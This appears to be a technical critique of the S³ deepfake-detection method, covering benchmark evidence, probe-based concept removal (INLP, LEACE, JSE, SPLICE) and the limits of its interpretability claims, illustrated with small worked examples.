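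This assumes that the images are independent, but the 400 pairs come from at most 140 test videos. If each video counted as a single observation, the standard error would be 0.019. The increase from 0.377 to 0.907 is far larger than either standard error, but neither accounts for differences between editing programs, which a test on e4e alone cannot measure.

Scores on e4e also vary unusually widely between detectors. Twelve detectors without S³, all trained on reenactment, had AUCs from 0.289 to 0.922 on e4e but only 0.520 to 0.716 on the ten synthesis programs. A method that happens to suit e4e can therefore gain a lot.

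e4e is not very new to some of the detectors, either. It uses the image generator StyleGAN, and the synthesis training set contains three versions of StyleGAN. This probably explains why plain Xception trained on synthesis already reached 0.991 on e4e.

Results on e4e may also be hard to reproduce. In *When Are Predictions Enough?*, Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026) tested 21 published DF40 detectors but excluded e4e and the detectors trained on face editing, because they could not reproduce the reported results in their setup. The S³ figures may still be correct, but they would be more convincing if another group had confirmed them. Wang and colleagues promise to publish their code once the paper is accepted. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public code, later version or independent replication.

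DF40 offers a broader test, with eight programs reserved for testing, but S³ was not tested on any of them. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) lists all eight. Four of them edit faces (CollabDiff, StarGAN, StarGANv2 and StyleCLIP), and the others are DeepFaceLab, HeyGen, MidJourney and WhichFaceIsReal.

These programs would also be a difficult test, since the 21 detectors that Pereira and colleagues examined had average AUCs between 0.36 and 0.88 on them. About two thirds of the researchers' test images also appeared in DF40's combined training list, so a developer would have to check for overlap between training and test data. The researchers found no such overlap in the lists for single categories, the kind of training set that S³ uses.

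### New programs but familiar videos

The S³ experiments correspond to the first of DF40's three protocols. The forgery methods change between training and testing, but all the real footage comes from FaceForensics++. Every reported result comes from this part of DF40, although the abstract refers to "multiple benchmarks". The experiments therefore don't show whether S³ helps when the camera, compression or type of scene also changes.

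Yermakov and colleagues found that results on FaceForensics++ data were a poor predictor of performance on other datasets. Every version of their detector trained on FaceForensics++ quickly reached its best AUC on that dataset's validation set, with almost no sign of overfitting. They therefore built a validation set from four other datasets, keeping its videos separate from their test videos. The finished GenD detectors averaged AUCs between 0.912 and 0.916 on 14 datasets they had not been trained on. Testing S³ on the same datasets would give much better evidence of how it performs on new footage.

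Deepfakes in circulation are even harder to detect. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector with a benchmark AUC above 0.95 would do no better than chance if it lost half of that AUC.

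### What general-purpose features already achieve

A detector may score well on new programs without having learned much about forgery. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (June 2026), Pagon, Shen and colleagues examined how much of a benchmark a network can solve without any training on deepfakes. They froze networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled data and trained only a linear classifier on the networks' features to separate real from fake. This classifier is a linear probe for the detection task, not for the forgery program.

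For faces, the researchers trained the classifier on Celeb-DF v2 and tested it on 22 forgery programs from Celeb-DF++. With DINOv3 features, it reached an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.830 for Effort, 0.723 for Xception and 0.691 for CLIP. On the video benchmark AIGVDBench, a linear classifier on features from the video network V-JEPA2 reached 0.885, close to Effort's 0.898 and better than eight of the ten best published detectors. The researchers conclude that such benchmarks mostly reward a general understanding of images or video and are a poor measure of forensic skill.

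That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. A general-purpose network may encode fine image patterns that are genuine evidence of forgery without being trained to find them. The best DINOv3 features for Celeb-DF++ came from layer 6 of 24, and early layers tend to represent texture more than content. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the layer that did best on the test data. At layer 11, the same kind of classifier scored 0.483, slightly below chance.

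Frozen features seem to do less well across many datasets. Yermakov and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final features of three frozen networks, using FaceForensics++, and got average AUCs between 0.707 and 0.760 on 14 other datasets. Adjusting just 0.03% of each network's parameters and adding two losses raised the averages above 0.91, so training the networks themselves on deepfakes evidently helps a great deal on those datasets.

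Pagon and colleagues did not test on DF40, so it is unknown how well frozen features would do in the S³ experiments. This would be easy to check by training a linear classifier on frozen DINOv3 features of the reenactment fakes and testing it on synthesis and editing. If it scored 0.84 on synthesis, it would match Xception with NAE while using no suppression. S³ would still have improved Xception, but that improvement would be weaker evidence about how to build a good detector.

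The audit also measures how much each forgery program's fakes differ from the training images by comparing the mean and covariance of their features. Fakes that were closer to the training fakes than to the training real images were generally easier to detect. On Celeb-DF++, the correlation between this measure and the AUC reached 0.63 in the layer where it was strongest. Applying the same measure to the 32 programs in the S³ experiments would show whether suppression helps more on fakes that differ greatly from the training fakes or on those that resemble them.

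## When the shortcut and the task share directions

Suppressing the method-sensitive subspace $S$ can harm a detector if the directions that distinguish forgery programs also help distinguish real images from fakes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe can find such mixed directions even when the network represents the two kinds of information separately. They call the unwanted label the concept and the classifier's intended job the main task. In deepfake detection, the concept would be the forgery method.

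### Why a probe uses task features

Kumar and colleagues give the probe almost ideal conditions. Apart from a boundary that passes through the origin, they assume the following.

1. The network is frozen, and its feature vector consists of two separate parts, the task features and the concept features.
2. A linear classifier can predict the concept label perfectly from the concept features alone.
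3. The task features also predict the concept label correctly for the margin points, which are the points closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only concept features.

Their lemma concerns the max-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest point. Under these assumptions, this probe always gives some weight to the task features. The concept features alone already allow 100% accuracy, but also using the task features puts the boundary farther from the nearest point.

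To see why, start with the probe that uses only concept features, and let $m$ be the distance from its boundary to the margin points. Now tilt the probe by a small angle $\theta$ towards a task direction that puts the margin points on the correct side. If a margin point has a reading of $b > 0$ along that direction, its distance becomes

$$m\cos\theta + b\sin\theta \approx m + b\,\theta - \tfrac12 m\,\theta^2.$$

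The gain grows with $\theta$ and the loss only with $\theta^2$, so a small enough tilt moves every margin point further from the boundary. The other points started further away, so a small enough tilt cannot make them the nearest. The original probe therefore did not have the largest margin.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that when a concept occupies a single feature, the probe uses the task features only if the third condition holds.

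The result is relevant to S³ because a probe trained with cross-entropy approaches the max-margin probe if the classes are separable, training continues long enough and there is no penalty on the weights. In practice, training stops earlier, so the lemma describes a tendency and does not predict how large the weights on task features will be.

### An example with three points

Suppose each feature vector has two entries, a task feature $t$ and a concept feature $c$. Two examples of the concept lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and one example without it lies at $(-1, -1)$. The concept feature alone separates the examples with the concept from the one without it, with a margin of 1. The max-margin probe points along $(1, 1)$ instead, which raises the margin to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

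Projecting out this direction gives

$$(t, c) \mapsto \left(\frac{t - c}{2},\ \frac{c - t}{2}\right).$$

| Before projection | After projection | Task feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 becomes 0 |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 becomes −1 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 becomes 0 |

Suppose the main classifier decides by the sign of $t$ and ignores the concept. Before the projection, it classifies all three points correctly. Afterwards its score is $(t - c)/2$, so it gives $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ the same score and misclassifies $(1, 3)$. The projection was meant to remove dependence on the concept, but it has made this classifier depend on the concept as strongly as on the task.

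A single exception can prevent this. If the data also contain an example of the concept at $(-1, 1)$, tilting the probe towards the task feature brings that point closer to the boundary. The best probe is then $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out leaves the task feature unchanged.

### Mixing and the loss of all information

Kumar and colleagues prove that when iterative nullspace projection (INLP) uses a probe that gives weight to both kinds of feature, the first round mixes them and later rounds cannot undo this. The damage is permanent because the removed direction contained task information. In the example, the first round moves both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ to the origin, and no later step can separate them. The proof relies on the fact that a projection has no inverse, but that alone does not imply damage to the task, since a projection that removes only the concept has no inverse either.

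The theorem also covers a probe that uses only task features. In that case, the first round of removal damages the task features and leaves the concept features intact. Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely, because the task features would have to predict the concept label perfectly and with a larger margin than any combination that includes the concept features.

Each new direction that INLP removes shortens the feature vectors, and after $d$ independent directions they are all zero. INLP usually stops when a new concept probe performs no better than chance. This rule offers little protection if the task and concept labels are correlated, because the task features keep new probes above chance until INLP has removed those features too.

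### Experiments on text

To test whether the theorem's conclusion holds without its assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same concept label, so the classifiers did not use the concept. They then applied INLP to these classifiers. A good removal method should leave them unchanged.

The experiments used one artificial dataset and three real ones. In the artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. The first real task was to recognise contradictions between two sentences, with negation words as the concept. The second was to recognise tweets that mention another user, with the author's gender as the concept. The third was to recognise the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the concept. The researchers varied the share of examples on which the task and concept labels agree, where 50%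 means no correlation. They kept the main classifier fixed while INLP changed its features.

On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation level except 50%. On both tweet tasks, it ended below 60% when the labels were correlated.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the artificial data with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, the classifier showed the mixing that the theorem predicts, since changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP started.

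Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial training, which reduced the classifier's use of negation words but did not eliminate it, and made no significant difference on the two tweet tasks. When they started from a classifier that ignored negation words, adversarial training made it use them. They also proved that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, a network that still uses the concept can match the probe accuracy of one that doesn't and have a larger margin on the main task. Low probe accuracy after gradient reversal is therefore weak evidence that a detector has stopped using method traces.

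### Complete removal with correlated labels

Replacing the probe with mean projection or LEACE does not avoid the problem. Both methods take their directions from class means, and a correlation between the shortcut and task labels also affects those means.

Suppose the features are the two labels, $t$ and $c$, each equal to 1 or −1, and they agree for 90% of images. The average $t$ is then 0.8 for images with $c = 1$ and −0.8 for images with $c = -1$, so the difference between the class means points along $(0.8, 1)$. Linear guardedness requires removing this direction, which leaves only the combination $t - 0.8c$.

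| Image | Share of images | Value of $t - 0.8c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 90% | 0.2 or −0.2 |
| Labels disagree | 10% | 1.8 or −1.8 |

The sign still matches $t$ in every case, but the common images are now nine times closer to zero than the exceptions. Once we add noise, most errors will occur among the common images, which an ordinary classifier labels most accurately.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, observed this reversal on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. In one of their training sets, the background matched the bird 90% of the time. Without any removal, a ResNet50 classifier correctly identified 98% and 92% of the birds in the two matching groups, and 77% and 73% in the two mismatched groups. After LEACE and a new head,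 the classifier associated each background with the opposite type of bird, and correctly identified 61% and 79% in the matching groups and 91% and 95% in the mismatched groups.

### Probes trained only on fakes

S³ avoids the most obvious form of this problem if its probe is trained only on fakes, because a constant real/fake label cannot be correlated with the method used to make each fake. Kumar and colleagues likewise train their reference probe on examples that share a task label.

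But the lemma's third condition is about features, which can still differ between programs, as when one program leaves a stronger cue than another. The following example, which is not from either paper, extends Kumar and colleagues' result to this case.

Suppose one feature measures general evidence of forgery and another measures a trace that depends on the program. Fakes from program A average $(3, 1)$, fakes from program B average $(1, -1)$, and real images average $(0, 0)$. Relative to the midpoint between the two fake averages, A is at $(1, 1)$ and B is at $(-1, -1)$, as in the three-point example. A max-margin probe with a constant term would again point along $(1, 1)$.

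The S³ probe has no constant term, so its boundary must pass through the origin. With these two features alone, its best direction would be $(0, 1)$, the trace by itself. But if any other feature has nearly the same value in all fakes, the probe can use it as a constant, and this protection may fail.

Suppose the developer projects out $(1, 1)$ and keeps a head that uses only the evidence feature. The score changes from $e$ to $(e - t)/2$, where $e$ is the evidence and $t$ is the trace.

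| Image | Evidence, trace | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fake from A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Average fake from B | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Average real image | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual real image | (0, −3) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fake from a new program | (1, 3) | 1 | −1 |

The detector still separates the training programs from the average real image, and it now treats A and B alike, as intended. But the trace, which previously had no effect on the score, can now make a real image look more fake than the actual fakes. The outcome is worse if B's fakes are simply a weaker version of A's, for instance with B at $(1, 0)$ and A at $(3, 0)$. The direction between the programs is then the same one that separates fakes from real images, so projection removes all the evidence.

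NSP changes gradients, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a related problem can occur. With this head, the ordinary gradient would only push the evidence up in fakes and down in real images. With $\alpha = 0.7$, NSP changes the direction of that push from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.65, -0.35)$, so training would also lower the trace in fakes and raise it in real images. The head could then learn to use this new difference.

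### How much overlap is there?

Wang and colleagues make two statements about overlap in S³ that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they write that method information is difficult to isolate because it is entangled with the signals that separate real from fake. Later they describe the method-sensitive subspace as complementary to transferable cues. Both could be true if the entangled signals were all shortcuts, but they do not show this.

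They also show that many of the neurons that matter most to the decision are highly sensitive to the method, but this doesn't prove that the head and the subspace overlap. Suppose the head is $(1, 0)$ and the method direction is $(0, 1)$. These are at right angles, yet a neuron that adds $(1, 1)$ lines up equally well with both.

A more direct diagnostic, which neither paper uses, is the share of the head's squared length that lies in $S$:

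$$q = \frac{|U_r^\top h|^2}{|h|^2}.$$

The share $q$ of the head's squared length that lies in the subspace is 0 if the head doesn't use the subspace and 1 if it uses nothing else. In the example with two programs, $h = (1, 0)$ and $S$ is the line along $(1, 1)$, so $q$ is 50%. A random three-dimensional subspace of Xception's 2,048-dimensional feature space would contain about 0.15% of the head's squared length on average. Calculating $q$ requires only the head's weights and $U_r$, so it takes almost no time.

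If $q$ is close to zero, projecting out $S$ will change little as long as the developer keeps the old head. A high $q$ is ambiguous, because $q$ should be high both for a detector that relies on shortcuts and for one whose transferable cues have ended up in $S$. It also depends on the scale of the features, since a large weight on a feature that barely varies has little effect on the score.

Measuring how much of the score gap between fakes and real images comes from $S$ avoids the scaling problem. If $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ are the average feature vectors of fakes and real images, this share is

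$$\frac{h^\top U_r U_r^\top (\mu_F - \mu_R)}{h^\top(\mu_F - \mu_R)}.$$

A developer can calculate the contribution of $S$ to the gap for fakes from a program that was left out of training for both the detector and the probe. If $S$ still contributes a large positive share, it probably contains a cue that transfers. If its contribution disappears or turns negative for several such programs, there is a good case for suppressing $S$.

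### Joint Subspace Estimation

Holstege and colleagues propose to find the task and concept directions together. Their method, Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), assumes that the two kinds of information lie in linear subspaces at right angles to each other. It fits one logistic regression for the concept label $y_c$ and another for the task label $y_t$, and minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\sum_i \ell(y_{c,i},\ w_c \cdot z_i + b_c) + \ell(y_{t,i},\ w_t \cdot z_i + b_t), \qquad w_c \cdot w_t = 0.$$

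The constraint makes the concept regression less likely to use a direction that the task regression needs. One pair of directions is rarely enough, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops.

1. Fit the pair. If the task direction passes two tests, project it out of the features and fit a new pair. Continue until a task direction fails.
2. Test the latest concept direction. By now there is little task information left for it to use. If it passes, add it to the concept subspace.
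3. Go back to the original features, project out all the concept directions found so far, and start again from step 1.
4. Stop when a concept direction fails. Project the concept subspace out of the original features and train a new head.

A concept direction must predict the concept label better than always guessing the more common answer would, and better than it predicts the task label. Task directions must pass the same two tests with the labels swapped. For each test, JSE compares cross-entropy losses on validation data, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer can adjust the second comparison if one label is inherently easier to predict.

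Both tests give equal weight to the four combinations of task and concept label. With a correlation of 90%, a background direction also predicts the type of bird quite well, so an ordinary average would hardly distinguish it from a bird-type direction. The difference shows up in birds whose background doesn't match their type, and equal weighting gives these few images half of the total weight. When Holstege and colleagues used an ordinary average, JSE did worse under strong correlations.

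They tested JSE on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair and the concept was the person's sex. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst of the four groups, averaged over five runs. The columns show how often the task and concept labels agreed in the training data; they agreed half the time in the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, 50% | 70% | 90% | CelebA, 50% | 70% | 90% |
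|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.3 | 83.6 | 72.4 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| INLP | 87.4 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| R-LACE | 87.5 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| LEACE | 87.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 74.4 |

All the methods do about equally well without a correlation. At a 90% correlation, JSE does much better than the others on both datasets, while LEACE and R-LACE do worse than removing nothing on Waterbirds. JSE has an advantage over the other removal methods because it uses the task labels to find its directions, but this seems fair, since anyone training a classifier has those labels.

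The results on text were weaker. In a task about contradictions between sentences, the concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. When the concept and the label agreed in 90% of examples, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% for JSE, 67.6% for LEACE and 49.7% without removal. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the language model BERT mixes information about the concept and the task during training. JSE's mistakes were still concentrated in the groups where the concept and the label disagreed, so it had probably removed too little of the concept.

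They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test on this task, using a BERT classifier trained on text without the exclamation marks. JSE left its accuracy intact, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation increased.

JSE's assumption that the task and concept directions are at right angles does not have to hold exactly. In artificial data where the angle was 75°, JSE removed a little of the task and left a little of the concept, but it still did better than the alternatives. It is more sensitive to small samples, particularly when the correlation is strong. INLP gets worse with more data because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that a task feature predicts the concept, and INLP then removes that feature.

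JSE does not provide linear guardedness, because the task features it preserves still predict the concept to some extent when the task and concept labels are correlated. This is acceptable for a deepfake detector, since the aim is to generalise better rather than to hide which program made an image.

A bigger obstacle is that JSE's tests need all four combinations of the labels, which forgery datasets cannot supply. A developer could fit the method regression on fakes only and the real/fake regression on all images, keep the constraint between them, and adapt the tests in a similar way. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the data would still lack examples like the waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, which make it possible for JSE to separate the background from the bird. In a forgery dataset, a program's trace never occurs in a real image, so it always predicts "fake" and JSE could wrongly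 identify it as a task direction.

### Preserving the task covariance

SPLICE, the method of Holsteg and colleagues mentioned earlier, keeps linear guardedness and adds a condition to protect the task. Let $C$ be the cross-covariance between the features and the concept label, and $D$ the cross-covariance between the features and the task label. SPLICE looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the features least, in average squared distance, while satisfying

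$$PC = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad PD = D.$$

The first condition is the one for linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. LEACE solves the same problem without the second condition.

The solution is again an oblique projection between whitening and its reversal:

$$P = \Sigma_z^{1/2}\, B\,(A^\top B)^{-1} A^\top\, \Sigma_z^{-1/2}.$$

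The columns of $A$ form an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to the whitened concept directions, $\Sigma_z^{-1/2}C$. The columns of $B$ span the whitened task directions, $\Sigma_z^{-1/2}D$, and everything orthogonal to both the whitened concept and task directions. If the whitened concept and task directions are orthogonal to each other, SPLICE and LEACE are identical.

Preserving the covariance does not restore lost information. In the example with 90% agreement, $C = (0.8, 1)$ and $D = (1, 0.8)$. LEACE changes the task feature from $t$ to $t - 0.8c$, and SPLICE changes it to

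$$\frac{t - 0.8c}{0.36}.$$

Dividing by 0.36 restores the covariance with $t$ to 1. The exceptions are still nine times as far from zero as the common images, so the ranking and the AUC are the same as with LEACE.

This is why SPLICE helps mainly when the head is frozen or regularised. A new head trained without regularisation can do the same rescaling itself, so it makes identical predictions after either projection. A frozen head cannot rescale the features, and a penalty on the weights discourages rescaling, so a task feature that has shrunk contributes too little compared with the other features.

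Holsteg and colleagues tested SPLICE in both situations. They report that, with a regularised head, it made predictions of professions from biographies fairer under a strong imbalance between men and women. In frozen language models, it removed gender stereotypes while keeping related factual information. These results are encouraging for text, but we can't infer from them how SPLICE would affect a deepfake detector.

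SPLICE assumes that the useful information lies in the directions that covary with the task label, and that no whitened direction belongs to both the concept and the task. If one did, $P$ would have to both remove and preserve it. In deepfake detection, this happens when one program's fakes are a weaker version of another's. Directions that nearly coincide are also a problem, because SPLICE must then greatly stretch the remaining features, along with their noise. In the example with two labels, the stretch factor is 2.8 when the labels agree 90% of the time and 5.3 when they agree 95% of the time.

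A developer could adapt SPLICE to S³'s setting by computing $C$ from the method labels of the fakes and $D$ from the real/fake labels of all images. In the earlier example, where programs A and B averaged $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the old head would then give both programs an average score of 2, compared with 1 after ordinary projection. A cut-off of 1, halfway between the original averages for fakes and real images, would still work.

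But $D$ describes everything that separates the training fakes from real images, including shortcuts. SPLICE removes the differences between programs and would preserve any trace they share. Computing $D$ from programs not used to train the detector would give a better estimate of what is worth preserving, but it would require holding out some of an already small set of programs.

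## What the interpretability claims establish

Wang and colleagues present S³ as an explanation as well as a remedy. They conclude that detectors fail on new programs because of cues in the method-sensitive subspace $S$, and they claim to identify the neurons carrying those cues. Higher AUC after suppression only weakly supports these conclusions, since an edit can help an overfitted detector for reasons unrelated to the forgery method. The more direct evidence is a test on projected features, several two-dimensional plots and scores for individual neurons.

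### Keeping only the subspace

The part of the features inside $S$ was enough to detect reenactment but not the other three categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that the directions in $S$ are shortcuts and directly cause the failure to generalize.

But the full features also do worse outside reenactment. If the detector was the Xception network of the main results, its AUC was already down to 0.677 on synthesis and 0.377 on editing. The editing result is especially hard to interpret because, once AUC is below 0.5, a further fall means that the features separate real from fake better, but with the ranking reversed.

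A random subspace could produce the same pattern. Suppose training has pushed real images and fakes 10 units apart along one direction $a$, and the noise in every other direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a dot product of about 0.022 with $a$, so the two groups would be about 0.22 apart along it, or about 22 times the noise's standard deviation. The random direction's AUC on the training category would be almost perfect, but it would probably fail on new programs because it would contain hardly any of the weaker cues that might transfer.

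$S$ needs to be compared with random subspaces of the same rank and with the high-variance subspace spanned by the first $r$ principal components of the features. In a trained detector, the difference between real and fake is likely to account for much of the variance, so the principal components should also do well on the training category. The result for $S$ would be informative if its AUC fell more on new programs than the AUC of other subspaces that do equally well on the training programs.

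Even then, the test would show only that the cues in $S$ transfer badly. Showing that they cause the failure would require removing $S$ and finding that detection of new programs improves more than it does after removing a control subspace.

### Dissolving clusters

The plots come from t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay near each other. For each image $i$, it converts distances into probabilities,

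$$p_{j \mid i} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|z_i - z_j|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

and chooses $\sigma_i$ so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the page until probabilities computed from their new distances match these as well as possible. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each image, a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense. The distance between two clusters on the page has little meaning.

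A t-SNE plot can also show clusters that aren't in the data, or hide clusters that are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example where the plot shows two obvious clusters although all the distances in the data are nearly equal. In another example, the plot is a shapeless blob although the data splits easily into two groups, apart from one point placed to disrupt the plot. Earlier theory had shown that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters.

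The plots from before suppression are still good evidence that the features encode the program. t-SNE doesn't use the method labels, so spurious clusters would be unlikely to match them. The plots from after suppression are much weaker evidence that the program information is gone, because clusters missing from a plot may still exist in the features. This is likely for the projected features, since ten synthesis programs can differ along nine directions and projecting out three leaves six.

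There are also two cases where the method that looks better in the plots has the lower AUC. For the Xception detector trained on synthesis, Wang and colleagues found that NAE blurred the program clusters more than NSP did, but NSP raised the average AUC on the other three categories by 0.018 and NAE raised it by 0.001. For the detector trained on reenactment and tested on synthesis, they saw a clearer boundary between real and fake with NSP, but NAE had the higher AUC (0.837 against 0.761). One possible reason is that t-SNE uses the whole feature vector while the head uses a single direction, so real and fake images can form separate groups that the head fails to tell apart.

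Probe accuracy would be a better measure of whether suppression removed the method information. After suppression, a developer would train a new linear probe and a small neural network to predict the program, then test both on fakes from new source videos. With ten equally common programs, chance accuracy is 10%. Neither probe's accuracy measures whether the detector transfers better, so the developer would also need to report the AUC on held-out programs.

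### Shortcut neurons

Wang and colleagues plot each neuron by its decision score and method score, and describe the neurons that score high on both as a distinct group. They say these shortcut neurons are the primary source of generalization failure.

With $\rho = 1/4$, NAE selects neurons in the top half for the decision score and the top quarter for the method score. If the scores were unrelated, one eighth of Xception's 1,536 neurons, or 192, would still qualify by chance. Only a number well above 192 would indicate that neurons important to the decision tend to be sensitive to the method. Many of the most decision-critical neurons also have high method scores, but a quarter of them would be in the top quarter by chance.

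A better test is to switch off other neurons that are equally important to the decision. With $r = 1$, the method score of neuron $i$ is

$$\sigma_1\,|u_1 \cdot \ell_i| = \sigma_1\,|\ell_i|\,|\cos\theta_i|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the neuron's vector $\ell_i$ and the leading method direction. A neuron can thus score highly because its vector is long or because it points along $u_1$, and only the second supports the claim. The control should therefore match the selected neurons on both decision score and vector length, so that the angle is the main remaining difference.

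A developer could sort the neurons into bins by these two quantities and replace each selected neuron with a random unselected one from the same bin. If 199 such replacement sets all raise the AUC on held-out programs less than the selected set does, the chance of this without a real difference is 1 in 200. If NAE selects nearly all the neurons in some bins, a smaller $\rho$ would leave enough unselected neurons for the comparison.

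The existing results count against the broad claim that these neurons are the main reason detectors fail. If they were, switching them off should help in most networks, but NAE had a large effect in only one trained detector. Under the linear approximation, the selected neurons in that detector did push its scores the wrong way on editing, but this doesn't show that they did so because they encode the forgery method.

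Wang and colleagues also report that NSP lowers the average method score and leaves decision scores about the same. However, the method score includes $\sigma_1$, which comes from a probe trained separately for each detector. If $\sigma_1$ falls from 5 to 4, every neuron's score falls by 20% even if no neuron has changed. Comparing $|\cos\theta_i|$ before and after NSP would remove the effect of $\sigma_1$.

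### Complementary subspaces

Wang and colleagues state in their conclusion that transferable cues and method-specific shortcuts occupy complementary subspaces. Orthogonal projection onto any subspace splits every feature vector into two orthogonal parts, one in the subspace and one in its complement, regardless of what those parts contain.

Suppose a shortcut lies along $(1, 0)$ and a transferable cue along $(0.6, 0.8)$, 53° apart. Projecting out the shortcut leaves $(0, 0.8)$ of the cue. This remainder is orthogonal to the shortcut, as it would be for any cue, but the projection has removed 36% of the cue's squared length. Someone who looked only at the projected features could not detect this loss.

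The claim covers both parts of the feature vector, so a developer could test it by training a new head on each part and measuring each head's AUC.

| Part used | Programs in training | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside $S$ | High | Near 0.5 |
| Outside $S$ | Slightly below the full features | Above the full features |

A probe for the method should also perform at chance outside $S$. The published test of projected features covers only the part inside $S$.

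Wang and colleagues' own warning that a rank of four or more may remove transferable cues is some evidence against the claim. All the directions in their ranking come from a probe that distinguishes programs. If the fourth contains transferable cues, at least some method information and some transferable information share a direction. A weaker claim, that the first two or three directions contain mostly shortcuts, is compatible with their results and would be enough to justify suppressing those directions.

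### Amnesic probing

Researchers studying language models have also asked whether a network uses the information a probe can find. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the features and measuring how much the network's behaviour changes. If it changes little, the property probably wasn't important to the task.

They applied this to BERT on word prediction, using INLP to remove six properties, one at a time, from its 768-number feature vectors. Five were grammatical, and the sixth was the type of named entity, such as a person or a place. One control removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any removal would cause. A second control gave the correct label back and retrained the word-prediction layer, to check whether losing the label accounted for the damage.

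The table shows word-prediction accuracy in per cent for four of the properties. Before removal, it was about 94% in every case.

| Property | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal | With label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
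| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. This is strong evidence against concluding that a model uses information just because a probe can detect it.

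The result for grammatical relations is much less informative. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was almost as damaging. Restoring the label did not repair the damage, so Elazar and colleagues infer that INLP had also removed unrelated features. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions available, and INLP and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67%.

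More precise removal reduces collateral damage but doesn't eliminate it if useful information covaries with the label. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the analysis for three properties. With INLP, random removal had a larger effect than targeted removal for two of the three. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and restoring the label also repaired more of the damage with those methods.

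For a deepfake detector, the corresponding experiment removes the program and measures the change in real/fake decisions. Both controls need changes. A few random directions contain so little of the head that removing almost any meaningful subspace would have a larger effect. A fairer control has the same share $q$ of the head's squared length as $S$. If $\hat h$ is the head's direction and $g$ a random direction at right angles to it, then

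$$u = \sqrt{q}\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-q}\,g$$

has exactly this share. Adding $r - 1$ random directions at right angles to both $h$ and $u$ makes a control subspace of rank $r$.

Restoring the label doesn't work at all here. Only fakes have a forgery program, so the restored label would identify the fake images to the classifier.

### Effects that the edit creates

An edit can also change a network's behaviour by activating something the network wasn't using. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. They studied activation patching, which runs a network on one input but replaces some of its internal activity with activity from another input. If the output changes accordingly, researchers often conclude that the replaced part carries the relevant information.

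Suppose a network has two features and outputs only the second, so $h = (0, 1)$. The features are $(1, 0)$ for input A and $(-1, 0)$ for input B. The first feature distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for both inputs, so the network outputs 0 for both.

Now patch only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from A into B:

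$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The output rises to 1, although replacing the whole feature vector would have left it at 0. The direction combines a difference that does not affect the output with a feature that the inputs never activate.

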